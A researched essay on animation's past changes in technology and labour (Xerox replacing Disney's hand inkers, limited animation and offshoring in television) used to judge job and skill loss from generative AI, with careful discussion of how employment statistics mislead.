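# What Animation's Past Technology Changes Show About Job and Skill Loss from Generative AI

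## How animation is made and how job loss is counted

Animation creates moving pictures from images produced one frame at a time. A cinema film runs at 24 frames a second, so even a short cartoon needs thousands of images, and studios have long split the work among specialists. They have also changed their methods several times. Photocopiers replaced people who traced drawings by hand, software replaced paint, and three-dimensional computer models replaced most drawing on paper. Meanwhile, much television work moved from Los Angeles to cheaper studios abroad. Generative AI tools, which produce images or video from a written prompt, a drawing or reference footage, are the latest change of this kind. Comparing them with earlier changes requires knowing who does what on a film, distinguishing a few terms that people often confuse, and treating the job counts with caution because they are of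 poor quality.

### One shot, drawn by hand

A hypothetical three-second shot of a girl picking up a cat lasts 72 frames. If animators hold each drawing for two frames, as they often do, the shot needs 36 drawings of the girl and 36 of the cat.

A storyboard artist first sketches the shot as a panel or two in a kind of comic strip of the whole film. Directors and storyboard artists decide how to tell the story visually at this stage, according to *Generative AI for Cel-Animation* (2025), a survey of AI tools for drawn film. A layout artist then turns the panel into working instructions that show the background, anything that passes in front of the characters, and a few key poses taken from the reference drawings of each character. Toon Boom's *Traditional Animation Workflow*, a guide from a maker of animation software, describes this step as the link between storyboard artist and animator.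 At a small studio, the storyboard artist or the animator does the layout.

The animator then decides how the girl moves and what she seems to be thinking. The animator roughly sketches only the main poses, perhaps eight of the girl's 36 drawings, and an in-betweener draws the other 28. A clean-up artist, often the animator's assistant, redraws the sketches as finished lines and keeps the girl's appearance consistent from shot to shot. The order and the division of labour vary. On *Bambi* (1942), the assistant cleaned up the animator's main poses first, according to *Cleaning up and in-betweening the animator's "extremes"* (*American Cinematographer*, January 1959). In Walt Disney Animation Studios' *Filmmaking Process*, the clean-up artists also fill in the missing drawings. Toon Boom notes that big studios have had separate departments for in-betweens and clean-up, while elsewhere a single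 animator may do everything.

The finished drawings then go to ink and paint. In the classic method, an inker traces each drawing onto the front of a transparent sheet called a cel, and a painter fills in the colours on the back. The invented shot needs 72 cels, and a feature film typically needed more than 100,000. A camera operator lays the cels of the girl and the cat over the painted background and photographs the stack frame by frame. Digital studios scan the drawings or make them on a screen, then colour them in software, and a compositor combines the layers on a computer.

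In-betweening was where many newcomers learned the trade. By 1931 Disney had three tiers (animator, assistant, in-betweener), and even an experienced recruit could start at the bottom. Art Babbitt had been a chief animator at the Terrytoons studio for three years when he joined Disney in 1932, and his first task was to in-between a crowd of pirates climbing a mast. New hires would have needed a week to get such a shot right, according to Babbitt Blog's *The First Disney Task* (2013); Babbitt finished it late the next day. Floyd Norman, who started in Disney's "Bullpen" in the 1950s, recalled on the site Jim Hill Media that the young artists there drew in-betweens for several established animators before moving up and being replaced by new beginners. Mark Henn took a similar route after Disney hired him in 1980, starting in its training programme and as an assistant in another animator's unit,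 according to *The Wish Makers* (2023) in the union magazine Keyframe. A studio that stops needing in-betweeners saves the cost of the drawings, but it also loses the job in which it used to train its animators.

### The same shot in computer animation

In computer animation (CG), artists have to build the girl and the cat before anyone can animate them. A modeller makes each one as a mesh, a three-dimensional digital surface. A rigger adds control points, which work a little like a puppet's strings, and other artists add colour and texture. The animator poses the model by moving the control points. Lighting artists place virtual lamps to set a mood or draw the eye to something in the story. Rendering, the last calculation, turns all this data into finished frames. AMT Lab's *Bringing Stories to Life* (2021) describes these stages at Pixar, the studio behind *Toy Story*, the first feature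 made entirely this way. *The Making of Toy Story*, by Henne, Hickel and colleagues, reports that the film took four years from story to finished frames.

Computer animation keeps the storyboard and layout stages of drawn animation but has no separate clean-up, inking or painting stages. Software calculates the frames between two poses, but someone still has to correct them. In *Thinking Animation* (2006), a handbook for animators moving from drawn to computer animation, Troy Saliba, who trained on drawn films, describes his first CG shot. He drew his main poses on paper, rebuilt them on the computer, and then did "what I call the in-between part" himself in a graph editor, a window where curves represent movement. In-betweening, which a junior colleague would have done in pencil on a drawn film, had become part of the animator's job.

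New specialisms replaced many of the old ones. *Explore the Exhibit*, on the website of the exhibition The Science Behind Pixar, introduces a character rigger, a shading technical director and a rendering supervisor, jobs with no counterpart on a hand-drawn film. Technical directors solve problems that don't arise when animators draw by hand. Walt Disney Animation Studios explains that, for a recent film full of furry animals, its technical directors found a way to show fur inside the animation software and worked with the riggers so that animators could pose a fox's tail and whiskers. Hand-drawn animation did not disappear altogether. In *Moana 2* (2024), the demigod Maui is a CG figure, but the tattoo that moves about on his skin is hand-drawn. Artists draw it, clean it up and colour it digitally before it goes onto the model.

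### The changes compared

The dates below are approximate. They mark when a change became common in American studios, usually some years after someone first tried it.

| Period | Change | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s onward | Limited animation for television | Many of the drawings, through fewer poses and more reuse |
| About 1960 onward | Xerography (photocopying onto cels) | Inkers' tracing by hand |
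| 1970s and 1980s | Runaway production (subcontracting, mostly abroad) | Los Angeles workers, chiefly in television |
| 1980s and 1990s | Digital ink and paint | Cels, paint and the camera stand |
| 1995 to mid-2000s | CG features | Most drawing on paper at the big feature studios |
| 2020s | Generative tools | Aimed at storyboards, in-betweens and colouring, among other tasks |

The third row comes from the union's own history. The Animation Guild, Local 839 of the stage and screen union IATSE, represents animation workers mainly around Los Angeles. Its *The '50s through the '90s* describes foreign subcontracting as a serious drain on employment from the 1970s, and says that virtually all television animation and ink and paint went overseas after the union lost a ten-week strike in 1982. *Thinking Animation* gives dates for the later rows: the 1980s for the television studio Hanna-Barbera's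 move to computers, 1995 for *Toy Story*, and 2003 for Disney's decision to give up hand-drawn features. Disney had dropped cels in 1990.

Two of the six rows, limited animation (a cheaper way of drawing) and runaway production (moving the drawing to cheaper places), involve no new machine. Both overlapped with the technical changes, so a fall in Los Angeles employment during the 1980s, for example, would not by itself show that computers caused the job losses. The same problem applies to generative AI, which arrived while studios were cutting staff for other reasons too.

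A table of successes also doesn't show how long some tasks resisted automation. Programmers were already trying to automate in-betweening, the drawing of frames between key frames, in the 1970s. Ed Catmull, who later co-founded Pixar, reviewed their systems in *The problems of computer-assisted animation* (1978). He concluded that the promised gains in output and quality had not come, and contrasted the simple drawings that suited the computer with the detailed ones that good animation used. Developers are now trying to automate the task again. *LinkTo-Anime* (2025), a paper presenting a dataset for research on drawn animation, cites ToonCrafter, a tool that generates in-between frames from given key frames, and several programs that colour line drawings.

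### Losing a task, a job or a skill

Writers on automation often use "job loss" to mean several things. *Task loss* means that a machine takes over a task, whether or not the people who did it keep their jobs. *Job displacement* means that a worker loses a job because the employer automates the work, moves it elsewhere or no longer wants it done. Either can happen without the other, as the following hypothetical example of a tracer shows.

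Ruth has spent ten years tracing animators' drawings onto cels when her studio buys a photocopier that does the same work in seconds. The machine has taken over all of her tracing, so the task loss is complete. If the studio dismisses her, she is also displaced. If it has her run the machine instead, feeding in drawings and wiping stray marks off the cels, she keeps her job. But if she can learn the new duties in a week and good tracing took her a year, the change is *deskilling*, which means the job needs less skill, judgement or training than before. The studio could also promote her to assistant animator. She would then have to construct figures instead of tracing someone else's lines, and if she managed it, she would have gone through *reskilling*, which means learning a different skill well enough that someone will pay for it.

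In all three cases Ruth's old skill has become obsolete. *Skill obsolescence* means that a skill loses its market value although its holder is as good at it as ever. Ruth's line is as steady on the day the photocopier arrives as it was the day before. Deskilling is a drop in the skill a job requires, whoever holds it. The distinction can matter for policy because a retraining course may help someone with an obsolete skill, but it does little for someone whose remaining job has become dull and easy to fill.

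Suppose instead that the studio buys no machine and sends the tracing to a subcontractor in another country. Ruth loses her job without any task loss, because someone else still does the tracing by hand. Employers still want her skill, but not near her home. These outcomes can also happen in sequence. The studio might move her to the photocopier, keep her there for years, and dismiss her when software makes the photocopier useless. A researcher who looked at the studio six months after the photocopier arrived would have recorded no displacement. Cheaper production may also lead the studio to make more films and hire more people, which is called the *output effect*, but Ruth won't necessarily be one of them.

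### What the counts measure

Arguments about animation jobs lean mostly on Guild membership and on federal occupational statistics. Neither is a count of animation jobs.

The Animation Guild's membership total does not directly measure employment, because people can remain members between jobs. The total may therefore hold up for a while after a wave of layoffs. The Guild says its contracts apply to members employed at signatory studios, meaning those that have signed with it. Coverage is automatic for people who work for these studios in Los Angeles County. *Remote Control* (2026), an article in the union's magazine, *Keyframe*, explains that people who live elsewhere and work on the same productions have mostly gone without coverage. The contracts also exclude genuine independent contractors. An encyclopedia article, *The Animation Guild, IATSE Local 839*, notes that a significant share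 of members now work in computer graphics for motion pictures, beyond the animated films that were once the union's whole territory.

The membership total can also grow without any hiring. It rose after 2021 partly because nearly 1,000 animation professionals gained clearance to unionise, and people who vote to join a union generally have the job already. This was still happening in August 2026, when remote staff at DreamWorks Animation ratified their first Guild contract (Lang, 2026, *DreamWorks Remote Workers Ratify First TAG Contract*). The unit had 108 eligible members, and a story artist on the negotiating committee said many of them had already worked in the industry for years, some for decades. The contract raised the unit's lowest hourly rate from $40.82 to $62.22, but it created no jobs. Using membership since 2021 to measure employment will therefore tend to understate the losses.

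Membership had dropped to 800 by 1987, which is fair evidence of what offshoring did to animation work in Los Angeles. We can infer very little from it about the amount of animation work worldwide, because much of the work had moved abroad.

Federal figures cover far more than union studios, but they include people who don't work in animation and leave out some who do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups animators with special effects artists in one occupation, which covers anyone who creates effects or animation for games, films, music videos or commercials. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* estimates that the occupation had 29,940 employees, of whom 12,280 worked in film and video. Software publishers, which include games companies, employed 4,360, and amusement parks and arcades employed 670. The film and video figure combines people who animate cartoons with people who add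 explosions to live-action films. Because the Bureau classifies workers by their duties, it counts a production coordinator at an animation studio under a different occupation.

A second problem is that the survey behind those estimates covers only wage and salary workers, part-time or full-time, and leaves out the self-employed. A separate Bureau series includes them. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* gives 51,900 jobs for 2025, 63 per cent of them self-employed. Without the self-employed, about 19,200 jobs remain, close to the survey's 19,970 for May of that year. Official figures for the same occupation in the same year can therefore differ by a factor of about two and a half. An animator who loses a staff job and goes freelance is no longer counted in the survey but is still counted in the broader series.

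The survey is even less reliable for trends. WageDex's *Special Effects Artists and Animators Salary*, a compilation of Bureau of Labor Statistics releases, puts the survey's employment estimate at 20,430 in May 2021, 35,990 a year later, a rise of 76 per cent, and 21,280 in May 2024. Hiring did pick up in those years, but hardly by that much. Each estimate pools three years of responses, which should smooth out sudden changes, so much of the jump probably comes from sampling and method. The 2023 estimate has a relative standard error of 5.8 per cent, which gives a plausible range of roughly 26,500 to 33,300. The Bureau also changed its estimation method in 2021 and had trouble collecting responses during the pandemic. It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not encourage using this survey to track employment over time.

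Better headcount data would still leave out much of what happened to Ruth. If she moves to the photocopier, the headcount stays the same however dull her work becomes. If her hours fall by half, she still counts as one employee. A headcount also doesn't show why a job ended. The hardest loss to find is among people trying to enter the trade. If no studio hires a young artist because software now draws the in-betweens, that artist has no job to lose and appears in no record of layoffs.

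## Task loss and job loss when photocopying replaced hand inking

Ruth, the invented tracer, had real counterparts at Disney's studio in Burbank. Between 1959 and 1961, the studio stopped having inkers trace animators' drawings onto cels and began copying the drawings with a Xerox camera. The inkers' main task disappeared almost completely within one feature film. What happened to the women who had done it is harder to establish, because witnesses and later historians disagree and Disney was cutting its animation staff for other reasons in the same years.

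### From pencil line to cel

Xerography copies images with static electricity. A camera projects the drawing onto an electrically charged plate, and the light drains the charge from the blank areas, leaving only the pencil lines charged. Powdered toner sticks to those lines, and an operator transfers the powder to a cel and fixes it there. Ub Iwerks, who ran special processes at Disney, adapted the method for animation. The studio tried it on a forest of thorns in *Sleeping Beauty* (1959), then used it throughout a short, *Goliath II* (1960), and a feature, *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961).

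Photocopying suited a film full of spotted dogs. The historian Charles Solomon explains in Smithsonian magazine's *How 'One Hundred and One Dalmatians' Saved Disney* that an animator could draw two, three or four puppies and stagger their movements to fill a scene with as many as it needed. But the copies were worse than good inking in some respects. Toner did not cling perfectly to the slick cel, so the lines came out slightly crumbly. They were also all one colour, usually black, brown or grey, whereas inkers had given the princess in *Sleeping Beauty* yellow outlines for her hair and blue ones for her dress. The studio had to accept a different-looking film to do without the inkers. Walt Disney disliked the look, but the animators were delighted because their own lines reached the screen for the first time.

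Several tasks survived. Painters still coloured each cel by hand until software replaced them after *The Little Mermaid* (1989), and a few inkers stayed to make small corrections. The animator Andreas Deja (2014) remembers visiting the ink and paint building while the studio was making its films of the early 1980s. He found plenty of painters but only a few inkers, who added details such as lips and eyelashes to human characters.

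The camera took over the inkers' tracing, but the drawing staff had to take over choosing which lines to keep. A rough drawing may have several lines where the finished one should have one, and a good inker could choose the right one. Phyllis Craig, who worked in the department, said animators had hardly needed to clean up their drawings because "the good inker knew what lines to pick up". Animation Obsessive's *Designing 'One Hundred and One Dalmatians'* quotes her and adds that animators now had to draw cleanly themselves. Some of them were much better at movement than at drawing, which made extra work for Iwao Takamoto, one of the artists who kept the drawings up to standard.

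### Who the inkers were

Disney reserved inking and painting for women and, for years, kept them out of nearly all other jobs. *Quick--Like a Bunny!* (Thompson, 2014), which draws on 22 oral histories from several studios, reproduces a letter that Disney sent to an applicant in 1939. The studio told her that women did no creative work on its cartoons, since "that work is performed entirely by young men", and that it did not consider girls for its training school. It said she could bring samples and apply for a job tracing or painting cels.

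The rule loosened during the war. Rae Medby, an inker who joined as a trainee in 1936, became an assistant animator in 1944, and several women drew for *Sleeping Beauty*. But most women stayed in Ink and Paint, which had its own building and which the staff called "the Nunnery". Craig, who started as a painter in 1952, recalled that most painters did not know how a cartoon was made. An inker in that position had little chance to learn another job before her own disappeared.

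Inking jobs paid poorly but were hard to get. Thompson reports that at the time of the 1941 Disney strike, ink and paint staff earned $18 a week while animators earned as much as $300. Zohn (2010), in *Coloring the Kingdom*, an article based on interviews with Medby's former colleagues, describes months of unpaid training with weekly eliminations. One inker recalled that Disney hired only three people from her class of 60. Learning to animate took ten years, and learning to ink took about half that. Joyce Carlson, who began inking in 1944, started production work after just two weeks' training, but her first assignments were wartime jobs such as military insignia, which were less demanding than tracing a leading character in a feature.

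Thompson, citing Zohn, gives a combined average for inkers and painters in the 1930s of eight to ten cels an hour. Supervisors walked the aisles telling women to hurry, and one worker remembered that the studio timed them and that the fastest had the safest jobs. During the last months of *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* (1937), Medby recorded 85 hours in one week.

By the 1950s the hardest cels took far longer to ink. In Jim Hill Media's *A Talk with a Disney Legend*, Carlson said that a character such as Cinderella might have twelve colours of line and take her more than an hour per cel. Craig remembered about sixteen inks for the two kings in *Sleeping Beauty*. In the three-second shot of the girl and the cat, the girl's 36 drawings would take an inker four hours at nine cels an hour, but most of a week at an hour each. This comparison overstates the general slowdown, because Carlson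 was describing the most difficult characters and could "whip up" mud or water quickly. Still, the time needed for such characters helps explain why a studio that wanted to save money looked at inking.

### Laid off, retrained or both

Craig gave the bluntest account of what happened next. *In Her Own Words* (Korkis, 2019) prints part of an interview with her for a 1992 book. She said that when Xerox came in, Disney laid off all but two or three inkers, whom it kept for registration, the job of lining up artwork exactly. It then offered the laid-off inkers places on the Xerox crew, or in painting if they had painted before. A few went to WED, the Disney company that designed theme-park attractions. Craig remembered the layoff as frightening.

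A 2020 article in Animation Magazine gives a milder account, saying that Disney retrained the inkers as camera operators and saved money mainly through higher output. The historian Mindy Johnson goes further, writing in *Once Upon a Dream* (Mindy Johnson Creative, 2018) that "no one was laid-off." She writes that Disney invited its best inkers to train on Xerox first, kept a handful for the remaining hand work, and found places at other studios for those who chose to leave.

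Much of the disagreement is about the order of events. If Disney dismissed an inker and took her back a few weeks later to run the camera, it both laid her off and retrained her. Craig describes both the dismissal and the rehiring. Two articles from the Walt Disney Archives also describe several outcomes. Carroll writes in *From Ink and Paint to Imagineering* that many inkers trained on the Xerox machine, returned to painting, left the company or went to WED. Vargas writes in *At the Helm of Ink & Paint* that some inkers stayed and others moved to Xerox or elsewhere in production.

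The claim that nobody lost her job is much harder to reconcile with the testimony. Carlson said in an interview on Cartoon Research that "they showed me the door." Grace Bailey, the head of Ink and Paint, had asked Carlson whether she wanted to move to painting, and Carlson said no. By Johnson's description, Carlson chose to leave. But the job she had done for sixteen years no longer existed, and inkers regarded painting as beneath them. Johnson also lists Carlson among the inkers whom Disney first invited to train on Xerox, but Carlson mentions only the painting offer. She may have forgotten the Xerox offer, since she was speaking nearly forty years later, or Disney may not have made it to every inker.

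Craig's account has weaknesses too. She spoke about thirty years after the layoffs, and she described other people losing their jobs, since she had moved from inking to colour work by *Sleeping Beauty*. But she had no obvious reason to exaggerate. She spoke warmly of Disney in the same interview, and Carlson's account supports hers on the main point.

Nobody says how many inkers took each route. Bailey oversaw more than 200 artists in 1954, according to Vargas, but that total includes painters. Vargas also quotes Bailey's later remark that "the crew got smaller", which makes it unlikely that the Xerox crew absorbed all the inkers. Absorbing them all would also have been an odd way to save money unless the same number of people made many more films. Disney released fewer animated features, going from five in the 1950s to three in the 1960s, and it had already stopped making shorts regularly.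 Each worker may well have produced more, but the studio's total output did not grow, so there was no output effect to restore the inkers' jobs.

Disney most likely abolished inking as an ordinary job, offered many of the inkers other work, and lost an unknown share of them. Craig's account and the Animation Magazine article could each be right about some of the women, but not all of them.

### Where the inkers went

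Carlson's later career is the best documented. She first took freelance inking jobs, which were easy to find because outside ink and paint services called former Disney inkers when studios were behind on a deadline. She also made miniature furniture for the Disney studio with other former inkers. A manager decided to keep these women on for the attractions Disney was designing for the 1964 New York World's Fair. WED hired Carlson in 1962, and she worked on the models and dolls for "it's a small world", then helped build new versions of the ride in Florida and Tokyo. According to Carroll, her career with the company lasted 56 years in all.

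Carlson's success also depended on her other skills and on timing. She had wanted to be an industrial designer before she went to Disney, had carved wood at school, and took art classes while working in Ink and Paint. She also lost her job just before the company needed model-makers. An inker with equally steady hands but no sculpting experience, or one who lost her job five years earlier, might not have found such an opening.

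Hand inking still had a market outside Disney. Medby worked at Disney on and off until the mid-1960s and later inked for the television studio Hanna-Barbera at a desk in her kitchen pantry. Zohn notes that Hanna-Barbera let staff take work home, which suited mothers working part-time. For a while at least, inking kept its value elsewhere in Los Angeles after losing it at Disney, and the growth of television studios made the loss of Disney work less harmful to inkers.

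People who knew colour stayed at the studio longer. Sylvia Roemer, who supervised the department that chose characters' colours, stayed for 33 years from 1944. Phyllis Craig worked with the first Xerox camera on *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* and left in 1964 to raise her children. She later returned to the industry, building on her knowledge of colour, which the camera hadn't affected. She worked at Hanna-Barbera and Marvel and ended up heading the colour department at Film Roman, according to Animation World Network's *Phyllis Craig*.

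Leota Toombs also went from Ink and Paint to theme-park design, but Xerox did not displace her. She had already moved from inking to in-betweening, and she left Disney in the 1940s to raise a family. Theme Park Tourist's *Leota Toombs Thomas* (2019) places her return about fifteen years later.

These few careers probably make the change look less harmful than it was. Interviewers sought out Carlson because she had become a celebrated Disney veteran, and Craig because she was respected in the trade. An inker who took a job in a shop in 1960 was much less likely to leave a record.

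### The camera and the losses on *Sleeping Beauty*

Disney cut animation staff around 1960 for at least three reasons: a big film had ended, the company wanted to spend less on animation, and photocopying had made inkers unnecessary. The timing of the cuts helps distinguish the effects of each.

The first layoffs came before the film's losses and before the general use of Xerox, so neither can explain them. In late summer 1958, Floyd Norman, then a young artist at the studio, overheard veterans discussing their plans for after "the layoff," as he recalls in Jim Hill Media's *When you work in animation*. *Sleeping Beauty* did not open until January 1959. Norman's supervisor explained that Disney always hired people for a feature and let many of them go when it was finished. Some inkers would presumably have lost work that winter even without photocopying.

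*Sleeping Beauty* then made matters worse. It cost $6 million and earned a little over $5 million, according to Smithsonian magazine, and executives discussed closing the animation studio. Norman writes that Roy Disney, who ran the business side, told his brother Walt to shrink the department or risk losing it all. The company as a whole was in better shape. *Less Animation*, a 1959 Forbes article, reports that revenue had risen from $4.9 million in 1948 to $48.6 million a decade later, while animation supplied a shrinking share of earnings. Disney made a profit of $3.4 million in fiscal 1959. It lost $1.34 million the next year, but *Look for Disney Comeback*, a contemporary financial report, attributes the loss to a write-down of about $5 million in the value of its films. Without the write-down, Disney would have made more than $1 million. The company could afford to keep animating, but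 it had better uses for its money, and an expensive department that had just made an unprofitable film was an obvious place to cut.

Comparing the inkers with animators and painters helps to isolate the camera's effect. After *One Hundred and One Dalmatians*, which was a hit, Disney dismissed several veteran animators, including Don Lusk and Bill Keil, and kept Norman, who was cheaper. The Xerox camera could not do an animator's job, so these losses had to do with wages. The painters worked in the same department as the inkers, on the same films and for the same company in the same financial state, yet twenty years later Deja found plenty of painters and hardly any inkers. The camera is needed to explain why Disney never rebuilt the inking staff when it went on making films, because the end of a film and the pressure on costs can explain only the layoffs in those years.

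The two causes were also connected. Disney used Xerox on a whole feature because animation had become too expensive, so the losses on *Sleeping Beauty* probably hastened the end of hand inking. The Xerox camera may then have protected the remaining jobs by making features affordable. This is plausible but hard to test, because the strong ticket sales of *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* could also have protected them.

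Writers often say the cuts reduced the animation staff from more than 500 to 75. The blog Animation Offshoring repeats these numbers, citing no source beyond a general list of further reading. The starting figure is believable, since Norman, in Jim Hill Media's *Toon Tuesday*, puts the animation staff of the 1950s at about 600, most of them on *Sleeping Beauty*. The figure of 75 is doubtful if it means everyone who made animated films. Ink and Paint alone had more than 200 people in 1954, and painters still had to colour every cel of the next feature by hand. Perhaps 75 was the number of animators and their assistants, or a low point between productions. Without a payroll or union count, the figure is good evidence only that the cut was large, not of how many jobs photocopying eliminated.

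### What the move to the Xerox crew meant

Craig gives evidence both that running the camera was a step down for the inkers who stayed and that it was a new trade. In the interview that Korkis published, she said the inkers and painters still at the studio did not want to join the Xerox crew because they saw it as "production line work". Elsewhere she said that you "really had to know what you were doing" to enlarge or reduce a drawing and place it correctly on the cel. Animation Obsessive notes that the process also involved toxic chemicals.

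These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the first describes how the women felt about the job beforehand and the second comes from someone who had done it. Inking had also been production-line work, with quotas, timed output and supervisors urging people on, but the craft compensated for this. Inkers ranked above painters in the studio. They could also see their own skill in a line that thinned and thickened in the right places, while even a competent camera operator's skill did not show in the film in this way.

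It is uncertain whether the change was deskilling, because none of these accounts includes how long it took to learn the camera or what the Xerox crew earned. An inker who learned to run the camera had certainly reskilled, but she had probably lost standing. The inkers who went back to painting had a clearer grievance, because the studio ranked painting below inking, the job they had worked their way up to.

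Resentment faded among the workers who remained. Painters had also complained, because they disliked painting up to a Xerox line, but Craig said everyone got used to it after a couple of years. By then, returning to hand inking would have been difficult even if Disney had wanted to. Craig, who had once inked cels herself, said decades later that she could no longer do it.

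## Deskilling and offshoring in television animation

Television animation is a clearer test of deskilling than Disney's Xerox crew. From 1957, television studios made cartoons with a small fraction of the usual number of drawings, and by the 1980s they were sending most of the remaining drawing abroad. Both changes saved money and reduced the amount of drawing done in Los Angeles, but only the switch to fewer drawings changed the skills artists needed to make each one.

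### Braverman's argument

The best-known theory of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, a socialist and former metalworker who published *Labor and Monopoly Capital* in 1974. He argued that managers break skilled jobs into simple tasks that people can learn quickly, and keep the planning and decisions for themselves and a few specialists. This lowers the wage bill. It also gives managers more control, because a worker who knows only one small task is easy to replace and has little say in how to do it.

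Dividing the work by skill saves money even if nobody works faster. Suppose an artist paid $10 an hour needs 40 hours to make the shot of the girl and the cat, but only ten of those hours require an animator's judgement. The studio pays $400. If it hires the animator for those ten hours and gives the other thirty to people who earn $4 an hour, it pays $220 for the same drawings.

Braverman saw the general trend of twentieth-century work as a loss of skill and of workers' control, according to *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis*. But Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he did not think every job gets duller. He also described how businesses moved into offices and services as machines pushed people out of factories, creating new kinds of work there.

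The main objection to Braverman's deskilling thesis is that new methods create skilled jobs too. *Defending Marx and Braverman* explains that he was writing against people who already took the growth of technical and professional jobs as a sign of rising skill. The debate continued long after his death, and Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked the thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds.

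Whether a new technology deskills work depends largely on which jobs one counts. If a studio replaces ten tracers with eight machine operators and two engineers, most of the jobs now need less skill, but two need more. A defender of Braverman will cite the eight operators as evidence of deskilling, and a critic will cite the two engineers against it. The important question for the tracers is whether any of them can become an engineer.

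Animation does not fit deskilling theory neatly, because studios such as Disney had divided up the work long before television. Television studios kept this division of labour but cut most of the drawings.

### A cartoon with 900 drawings

William Hanna and Joseph Barbera made the *Tom and Jerry* cartoons at MGM until the studio ended the series in 1957. MGM had found that it could make almost 90 per cent as much money by reissuing old cartoons, Barbera recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Saturday Morning Turf Now Being Invaded* (1985). MGM therefore cut these jobs because of reissues, not limited animation. The best offer Hanna and Barbera could then get was a television contract at $2,700 for a five-minute cartoon.

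The rough comparison below uses Barbera's totals to calculate costs per minute and per drawing, assuming both cartoons are five minutes long.

| | MGM cinema cartoon | First television contract |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $45,000 to $65,000 | $2,700 |
| Budget per minute | $9,000 to $13,000 | $540 |
| Drawings | 26,000 | 800 to 900 |
| Budget per drawing | $1.73 to $2.50 | $3.00 to $3.38 |

The budget per minute fell by about 95 per cent, but the budget per drawing rose. Hanna and Barbera saved money by using fewer drawings, and there is no sign in these figures that they also made each drawing more cheaply. Artists did not necessarily earn more, because scripts, voices and music cost money however few drawings a cartoon has, so they take up a larger share of a small budget.

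The drawing counts may not be comparable. Five minutes of film has only 7,200 frames, so Barbera's 26,000 drawings must include rough sketches, clean-ups or separate cels for each character. If his television figure leaves these out, the real reduction was smaller. The cost comparison is more reliable. Many *Tom and Jerry* cartoons ran closer to seven minutes than five, but even so, MGM spent about twelve times as much per minute, or more.

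At 800 to 900 drawings for 7,200 frames, a new drawing appears every eight or nine frames on average. The three-second shot of the girl and the cat, which needed 72 finished drawings in full animation, would get eight or nine. The girl might stand still while one arm moves on a separate cel. The cat might slide into her arms as a single drawing, and the audience could learn from a line of dialogue that it was heavy. To show her walking, the studio could photograph the same few drawings of her legs repeatedly while the background moved behind her.

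Some limited animation cost more. *A Charlie Brown Christmas* (1965) had a budget of $76,000 for a half-hour programme, or about $2,500 a minute. That was nearly five times the rate in Hanna and Barbera's first contract, but still far below what MGM had paid.

Limited animation removed a lot of in-betweening and much of the animator's acting, but someone had to decide which movements the audience would not miss. Designers had to create characters that worked in pieces. Yogi Bear's collar hid the join between a moving head and a still body. Writers and voice actors had to convey through dialogue what an animator would once have shown with gestures. At Filmation, a Los Angeles television studio that reused its drawings heavily, editors learned to cut from one stock shot to another after a second or two, before viewers could notice that the details did not match.

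The objection to Braverman is partly right, because limited animation relied more on design, writing and planning. But these were mostly existing jobs, and a studio needs far fewer character designers than in-betweeners. Drawing the movement did take less skill than it had at MGM.

Experienced animators may still have been able to do more than their jobs required. Barbera compared full and limited animation to Rolls-Royces and Ford Tempos, and said his studio could still do the finest animation in the world but that "no one will put up the money for it". As an employer, he had an obvious interest in saying so, but a reader's comment on Cartoon Research makes a similar point about Filmation's *Zorro*, which the studio sent to Japan to be animated. The reader found it livelier than Filmation's American work and blamed the studio's limited methods, not its artists' talent. Beginners had less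 chance to become that good because they had fewer movements to draw.

### Which work went abroad

American studios tried subcontracting work abroad before it saved them much money. In the late 1950s, the producers of *Rocky and Bullwinkle* kept writing and storyboards in the United States and sent labour-intensive work such as inking and painting to Mexico City. Shipping and customs costs reduced the savings on such projects, and the producers were unhappy with the quality. Subcontracting grew in the 1960s, and in the early 1970s Hanna-Barbera began sending more and more work to South Korea and Taiwan.

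By 1985, Hanna-Barbera's staff in Los Angeles designed the characters, the look of a show and the key drawings, and partner studios in Australia and Taipei animated it. In-betweening, clean-up, inking, painting and most of the animation itself left Los Angeles, while writing, character design and storyboards stayed. Layout stayed as well, according to the student blog post *The Animation Guild Strikes!* (2016), which argues that studios kept these jobs because they had a large effect on the finished film. Being near the buyers probably helped too, since Barbera described having to win over new network executives every couple of years.

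This is close to the split Braverman described, with planning in one place and execution in another. Limited animation may have made that split possible. Bud Hester, the union's business representative, told the Los Angeles Times that Hanna-Barbera's cheap method had begun a wave of cost-cutting that sent the work overseas. If the girl stands still and only her mouth moves, an artist in another country can work almost entirely from a storyboard and a sheet of reference drawings, but the artist may need to talk to the director if she has to look pleased and slightly afraid of being scratched.

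Filmation's history counts against a simple version of this argument. The studio reused drawings as much as any of its competitors, yet it kept almost all its animation in the United States until the late 1980s, with *Zorro* as an exception. Reuse could make subcontracting less necessary, because the studio paid no new wages for a drawing from its own library. Fuller animation was also offshored. By the 1980s, Japanese studios were animating American series with more movement than American television studios usually gave them.

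Work kept moving after it left the United States. Lou Scheimer, Filmation's president, said in a 1987 interview reprinted by Cartoon Research that Japanese prices had almost reached American ones. He had seen jobs move from Japan to Korea, then to Taiwan and sometimes the Philippines. Drawings for Korean studios were no more standardised than those for Japanese studios, so lower prices probably explain the later moves. Studios sent work abroad because wages were lower there, though limited animation probably made the work easier to describe to a distant studio.

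Even simple drawings needed supervision. Barbera complained that companies new to subcontracting would find that "the film arrives and it isn't right", and said the arrangement worked only if the American studio became a partner in the foreign one. Scheimer objected that a studio could not control every step from script to final print once much of the work was overseas. This fits badly with the part of Braverman's thesis about control, because studios gave up some control over the drawings. But they gained a stronger position against their employees in Los Angeles, who could no longer stop production so easily.

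Barbera also said new companies had to go abroad because there was too little animation talent at home. Hester answered that the union "could have trained and advanced people here" if Hanna-Barbera had not started sending work away. Both may have been right by 1985, since studios that had stopped training in-betweeners would eventually have run short of experienced animators.

### The failed residuals drive of 1969

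In 1969, in its first big dispute of the television era, the Los Angeles cartoonists' union, Local 839, tried to win residuals for animation artists and writers. Residuals are payments that writers or performers receive when a broadcaster shows their work again. The Animation Guild, as the local now calls itself, says employers laid off ink-and-paint workers to split the membership and thwart a strike vote.

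The Guild gives no numbers and tells only one side of the story. But the tactic made sense, because the drive was for artists and writers, and a painter would have been risking her wages for a payment she might never receive. A layoff in her department would have made that risk clear.

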